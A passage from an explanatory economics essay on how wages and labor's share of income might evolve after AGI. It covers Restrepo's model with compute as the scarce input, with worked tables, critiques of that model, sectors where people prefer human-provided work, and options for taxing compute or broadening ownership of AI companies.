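The arithmetic supports Trammell as long as σ = 1. If the combined number of machines and workers grows a thousandfold, the wage falls by 29 percent with a 5 percent resource share, by half with a 10 percent share and by 97 percent with a 50 percent share. With a 5 percent share, the number would have to grow 10^20-fold for the wage to fall by 90 percent. But if resources are hard to replace, wages can collapse much sooner, as in the example with σ = 0.5. Barnett's long-run forecast is therefore most plausible if the resource share eventually rises far above its present level.

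To support the forecast for the next 20 years, Barnett relies less on fixed inputs and more on the possibility that AI workers multiply faster than factories, roads and other physical capital. Doubling the American railroad network, for example, would take far longer than doubling the supply of compute. But people can build more railroads, so a shortage of them could depress wages for years without lowering them permanently.

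Automated research could raise wages in the meantime. In another extension, Korinek and Suh let machines take over research tasks as well as production. A growing stock of capital then speeds up discovery, and discoveries raise output, which pays for more capital. Growth becomes explosive once

Γ/[(1 − Φ)(1 − θ)] > 1,

where Γ is the automated fraction of research tasks, Φ is the automated fraction of production tasks, and θ measures how far existing knowledge makes new discoveries easier. If Γ is one half and θ is zero, the threshold is Φ = 50 percent. If discoveries become much harder as knowledge accumulates, with θ = −3, the threshold is 87.5 percent. Beyond it, the model's output becomes infinite in finite time, which no real economy could achieve. Wages rise with output because better technology raises the returns to every input.

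This extension has no fixed input. Korinek and Suh expect fixed inputs eventually to limit both production and research, and leave a model combining the two forces for later work. Eden and Kuruc offer a rough comparison, though they study human populations, not AI. More people must share the same resources, but they also produce more ideas. In their model, a larger population raises income per person if the long-run response of knowledge to the number of people exceeds the resource share. They cite estimates between 0.2 and 0.5 for that response, and the resource share is around 0.05.

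With a response of one third, a resource share of 5 percent and a capital share of one third, their formula implies that doubling the population eventually raises income per person by about 34 percent. If AI workers contributed to research as people do, the benefit from new ideas would far outweigh the crowding. The balance would reverse if the resource share rose above one third, and it could also reverse if research could not use so many additional workers at once. Trammell and Korinek mention that discoveries may depend on experiments that must run one after another, or on practical experience that accumulates only as fast as the economy grows.

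Barnett accepts that innovation may keep wages up for many years after AGI arrives. He also distinguishes wages from welfare, since people could live on dividends, public support or charity. Taxes on resources could fund some of that support, but they could raise no more than the resource share of income, which is why Trammell and Patel think such taxes alone could not contain inequality. The taxes could still do a lot to reduce poverty. If the resource share were 5 percent in an economy a hundred times as large as today's, it would equal five times today's total income.

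## Working out wages when compute is the scarce input

A fixed input such as land can hold wages down as machines multiply, but people can keep building compute. Restrepo, a Yale economist and member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, works out what people would earn in the long run if compute were the scarce input. His model assumes that AI eventually becomes able to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of compute, and that the stock of compute grows without limit. For physical work, "compute" includes the energy and machinery that the AI controls.

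### From tasks to wages

People or compute can do each kind of work, and their contributions simply add up:

work done = labor + compute/c.

The compute requirement, c, is the amount of compute needed to replace one worker. It varies by task, and it is infinite until someone develops an AI that can do the task.

Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work has to expand for the economy to keep growing, or its price rises without limit. Likely examples are producing energy, moving goods and doing science. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount while the economy grows, without its price rising very far. Restrepo's examples include crafts, hospitality, customer support and academic economics.

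Few kinds of work may meet the second definition. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast episode about the paper, Benzell and Fradkin suggest that work is supplementary if its elasticity of substitution with other work is above 1. But if that elasticity is constant at 2, a hundredfold rise in output raises the price of a fixed amount of work tenfold. The price keeps rising as output grows, so such work is a bottleneck under the paper's definition.

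Compute is eventually used in all bottleneck work. If only people did this work, the amount done could not keep up with the rest of the economy, so its price would rise until compute became the cheaper way to do more of it. Comparative advantage doesn't prevent this, because compute is like a trading partner so much larger than the other that it produces both goods and sets their relative price.

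From then on, a worker is worth as much as the compute that would replace them. If Q is the stock of compute, L is labor and A is the output from one more unit of compute, then

output = A·(Q + c·L) and wage = A·c,

where c is the requirement of the task in which a worker saves the most compute.

In a small example of how an economy reaches that point, output is the square root of the product of office work and care work. A unit of office work takes 1 unit of compute, and a unit of care work takes 4. There is 1 unit of labor, and everyone can do both tasks.

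| Compute | Output | Wage | Price of compute | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 (first addition) | 100% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 4 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 36 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 10% |
| 396 | 100 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 1% |

Compute goes into office work first, and people gradually move to care. Once there is 1 unit of compute, everyone works in care. As compute grows from 1 unit to 4, their work becomes more valuable and the wage doubles. At 4 units, it becomes worthwhile to use compute for care too. Each worker then does the work of 4 units of compute worth 0.25 each, so the wage stays at 1 however large the economy grows.

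The final wage depends on the ratio of the two compute requirements. If office work also took 4 units of compute, the wage would end at its starting level of 0.5. In Korinek and Suh's benchmark, one machine replaces one worker in every task, so wages likewise fall back to their original level. An algorithm that halves both requirements doubles long-run output without changing the wage, while one that reduces only the compute needed for care lowers the wage.

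People in supplementary work earn less than A·c, because firms would automate the work if the wage rose above that. At the example's prices, a musician whose performance takes 10 units of compute to replace can earn at most 2.5. Restrepo suggests that "much of today's work" may stay human because it would pay too little to be worth automating. He raises this only as a possibility, though Fortune (2026) reported that the paper argues most human work won't be automated.

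The wage stops rising only if technology stops improving. In an extension of the model, compute also does research. If compute grows at a rate g, technology grows at g/β and output at g·(1 + 1/β), where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With g at 20 percent and β at 2, output grows 30 percent a year. Restrepo emphasizes that wages become detached from output, but his equation implies that they rise with technology, here by 10 percent a year. Labor's share of income still goes to zero. Growth can explode in Korinek and Suh's model when research is automated, but it doesn't here because Restrepo fixes the growth rate of compute instead of letting a richer economy build it faster.

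### Compute measured against human brains

The labor share in the long-run economy is at most c·L/(Q + c·L), where L is the number of workers, c is the compute equivalent to one worker, and Q is the economy's compute. Restrepo's estimate of c is the computing power of a human brain, somewhere between 10^15 and 10^18 FLOP/s. At the low end, 4 billion workers are equivalent to 4 × 10^24 FLOP/s.

| Labor share | Total compute at 10^15 FLOP/s per worker | Total compute at 10^18 FLOP/s per worker |
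|---|---|---|
| 99.8% | 10^22 | 10^25 |
| 50% | 4 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^27 |
| 4% | 10^26 | 10^29 |

These numbers illustrate the long-run formula and are not a forecast. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) cites an estimate that the world's AI compute was already about 10^22 FLOP/s in 2025. Yet labor received far less than 99.8 percent of income. The formula leaves out buildings and other ordinary capital, and it applies only once compute does all bottleneck work. A brain's speed is also a rough stand-in for c, since an AI might need much more or much less computation to do the same job.

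The thousandfold uncertainty about the brain matters less if compute grows quickly. A thousandfold increase takes seven and a half years at the recent pace of 2.5-fold a year, but 38 years at 20 percent a year.

Compute is scarce in this economy, but labor's share still goes to zero because compute keeps growing. The workers' term in the formula, c·L, never shrinks. If compute stopped growing at 4 × 10^24 FLOP/s, the low-end estimate of labor's share would stay at 50 percent. Output would also stop growing unless technology improved.

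Restrepo assumes that compute grows without explaining why. In *Discussion*, a comment for the same conference volume, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that this growth will continue. The yearly improvement in microprocessor performance per dollar fell from 48 percent in 1994–2004 to 8 percent in 2008–2013, and they expect AI chips to run into the same physical limits. Without cheaper chips or better algorithms, more compute would require proportionally more spending.

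The cost of adding compute is a serious obstacle while people still do much of the bottleneck work, because output then grows more slowly than compute. Once compute does all of that work, output grows in proportion to compute, and the economy can keep paying for more as long as each chip produces more than it costs to replace.

### Gradual and sudden transitions

In the example, AI could do both tasks from the start, and only a lack of compute delayed automation. Restrepo proves that when compute limits the speed of automation in this way, total wages rise continuously, provided that more compute in one kind of work makes the other kinds more valuable. Each group's tasks are automated in order, from the lowest compute requirement to the highest. Workers' pay may fall gradually while they are leaving a task, but it doesn't change suddenly.

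The pace of automation could instead depend on progress in algorithms. Suppose AI can do office work from the start, but nobody finds a way to automate care work until the economy has 100 units of compute.

| | Output | Wage | Price of compute | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the discovery | 10 | 5 | 0.05 | 50% |
| Just after | 26 | 1 | 0.25 | 4% |

Before the discovery, all 100 units of compute do office work, so compute is cheap and care workers are very scarce. Afterwards, compute can also do care work, which makes compute five times as valuable and eliminates the care workers' premium. Output rises 160 percent, while the wage falls 80 percent.

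These workers end with the same wage of 1 whether the discovery comes early or late, and they earn more in the meantime if it comes late. The harm comes from the sudden drop, since they may have trained for years or taken out a mortgage expecting to earn 5. If there are several kinds of workers, those whose tasks remain hard to automate can gain while others lose, so inequality may also rise sharply.

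In a real transition, cost would probably set the pace of automation in some work, and missing capabilities would hold it back in other work. Thompson and colleagues point to computer vision as a case where cost matters. Svanberg and co-authors estimated in 2024 that people would remain cheaper for many vision tasks for decades, even if the cost of automating them halved every year. Where the capability is missing, each breakthrough could bring a sudden loss.

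### The no-AGI zone

Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below their level in an economy without AI. Suppose a representative 1 percent of workers moved to a separate zone and produced everything the old way. With constant returns to scale, they would produce 1 percent of the old economy's output, which equals 1 percent of its total wages because all its output went to wages. The rest of the economy would lose what those workers now add, which is their current wages. A competitive economy already gets as much output as it can from its resources, so the move cannot raise total output. Current wages must therefore be at least as high as the old ones.

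The proof compares the AGI economy with one that has no compute, but today's economy is already partly automated. In the example, the result held even when the wage fell from 5 to 1, because 1 is still above the original 0.5. This supports Thompson and colleagues, who doubt whether workers would gain by moving from today's partial automation to full automation.

The argument also requires people and compute to be the only scarce inputs. If production also needs land or energy, the zone must take some from the AGI economy, which may have a more valuable use for it. Benzell and Fradkin compare the zone to a forest where anyone can go and cut wood, but an advanced AI might need that wood first.

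Wages can fall, but wages plus the income from all inputs other than compute cannot. In the earlier example of a compute shortage, the first unit of compute lowered the wage from 2.83 to 2.00, but wages and old capital's earnings together rose from 5.66 to 6.00. Restrepo concludes that AGI "cannot make us collectively worse off", because people own land just as they own their labor. But someone who rents a home and owns no land could still be worse off. Restrepo also expects AGI to expand the supply of land and energy, which would help renters by an unknown amount.

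### Whether any human work stays scarce

Labor's share of income could settle above zero if compute could never do some bottleneck work. Bara argues that physical work may be such a bottleneck. The argument builds on Moravec's paradox, the observation that some things people do effortlessly, such as handling objects, are much harder for computers than mathematics. If physical work earns half of income in a Cobb-Douglas economy and only people can do it, labor keeps half of income however much compute there is.

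Bara presents this as dropping an assumption that all tasks take the same amount of compute to automate, but compute requirements already differ between tasks in Restrepo's model. Labor keeps a lasting share of income only if some task's compute requirement is infinite or compute stops growing. A very large requirement only delays the fall in labor's share.

A numerical example in the note shows the delay. It assumes that physical work takes ten million times as much compute as cognitive work and that compute grows 22 percent a year. Labor's share falls to 50 percent after about 12 years and stays there until year 92, when compute begins to do physical work too. The note puts the share at zero by year 100, but the long-run formula gives 17 percent for that year and a fall below 1 percent around year 115. The dates mean little because the example assumes only half a million full-time workers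 and compute that grows far more slowly than it has recently.

The claim that some work would take infinite compute to replicate is hard to defend for purely physical skill, since human brains control hands with a finite amount of computation. It is easier to defend where buyers want a person to do the work. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, in which human struggle is much of what spectators pay for. Restrepo replies, more convincingly for medicine than for sport, that enough compute can make up for a missing human touch. He asks who would insist on a human therapist when a superhuman team was available at any hour.

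Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, and Trammell discussed such work in a June 2026 interview with Patel. Imas expects scarcity in what he calls the relational sector, the goods and services that buyers value more because a human is involved. The sector could include doctors if patients paid extra to hear a diagnosis from a person, even after machines did everything else. In an experiment with real money, Imas and colleagues found that people valued a unique art print much more when a human had made it. The human-made print lost much of its value when there were 500 copies, but the number of copies didn't affect the value of the AI version.

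Even if people prefer services provided by humans, labor's share depends on how they spend their money as machine-made goods become abundant. If they soon have all they want of those goods, the goods' value falls faster than their quantity rises, and spending shifts toward human services. If machines keep producing new kinds of goods, spending may go to those instead. Trammell imagines a Mongolian centuries ago predicting that people would one day have enough horses, yogurt and yurts, and would spend the rest of their income on singers. People got richer, but new products appeared and singers' share of spending stayed negligible. Trammell expects this to happen again, though he says it could go either way.

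In Restrepo's model, the price of compute settles at a constant level, but the price of a given amount of computation has fallen for decades. Trammell offers a pessimistic version of Moore's law, in which the value of computation halves every 18 months because people run out of uses for it. Patel argues that AI may have ended this pattern, since an H100 chip cost more to rent in mid-2026 than three years before. One chip's rental price is weak evidence, for the reasons given earlier. If uses for compute did run out, compute's share of income could fall even as its quantity grew, and labor's share might not go to zero.

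Thompson and colleagues point out that the model's production function covers consumers' preferences as well as technology, so assuming constant returns to scale means assuming that people who get richer buy more of everything in the same proportions. In reality, they shift their spending toward health care, education and entertainment. Imas says that economists lack the data on consumer demand needed to predict how far spending would shift.

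Labor's share of income could be low even if most people did prefer human services. Trammell points out that people who never tire of what machines can produce, such as those who want to explore the universe, have more reason to save. In the long run they would own most of the wealth, and their spending would determine labor's share.

### Ownership and taxation

In the example of a sudden transition, compensating workers for the fall in their wage would take 4 of the 16 units of extra output. As compute grew, the same payment would be a smaller share of output, under 2 percent with 1,000 units of compute. This fits Korinek's argument that a "small sliver" of AGI's output could make up for workers' losses, although politics might prevent it.

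Restrepo suggests that governments could either redistribute the income as a universal income, or treat compute as a public resource, like land, and distribute its returns. The model cannot show what either policy would cost, because it assumes that compute grows at the same rate whatever its owners earn, whereas in practice investors have to build it.

That makes taxing compute different from taxing land, as Korinek and Lockwood (2026) explain in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*. If a government takes half the rent on a corner site, the site is still there. But the $100 chip from earlier must earn $31.50 a year to attract investors. A 20 percent tax on those earnings leaves $25.20, barely enough to cover the chip's $25 loss of value. Investors would buy fewer chips until the rental price rose to about $39, so users of compute would bear much of the tax.

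A shortage makes the distinction harder to apply. If the chip rents for $50, the extra $18.50 is a quasi-rent. Taxing it would not remove any existing chips, but the prospect of earning it persuades firms to build more factories. Korinek and Lockwood warn against heavily taxing inputs that only appear fixed in the short run. If a government cannot tell these from truly fixed inputs and must tax both at one rate, the best rate is higher than it would be for reproducible capital alone, because part of the tax falls on inputs whose supply cannot shrink.

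While people still do most of the consumption, Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on consumption taxes, including taxes on AI services sold to households but not on those that businesses use in production. They reserve compute taxes mainly for a later stage, in which AI systems own most capital and reinvest their earnings, so little of that income reaches human consumers. In their simplest model, the best tax at that stage takes about 4 percent of the AI's capital each year, which equals the rate at which people discount the future. If people are less willing to put off consumption and capital earns 20 percent, the best tax rises to about 11 percent.

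Broader ownership would reduce the need for such taxes. Korinek and Lockwood discuss public investment funds and "universal basic capital", which would give everyone a stake in AI companies. Imas prefers shares to a monthly government check because people would own them as property, and a new government could not cancel them as easily. It is hard to know which companies' shares to hand out. Trammell suggests using a broad tax to buy shares on the market, which would avoid singling out a few famous firms. This portfolio would leave out private companies, but Trammell estimates that, excluding the smallest firms, they make up well under 20 percent of the total value of all companies.
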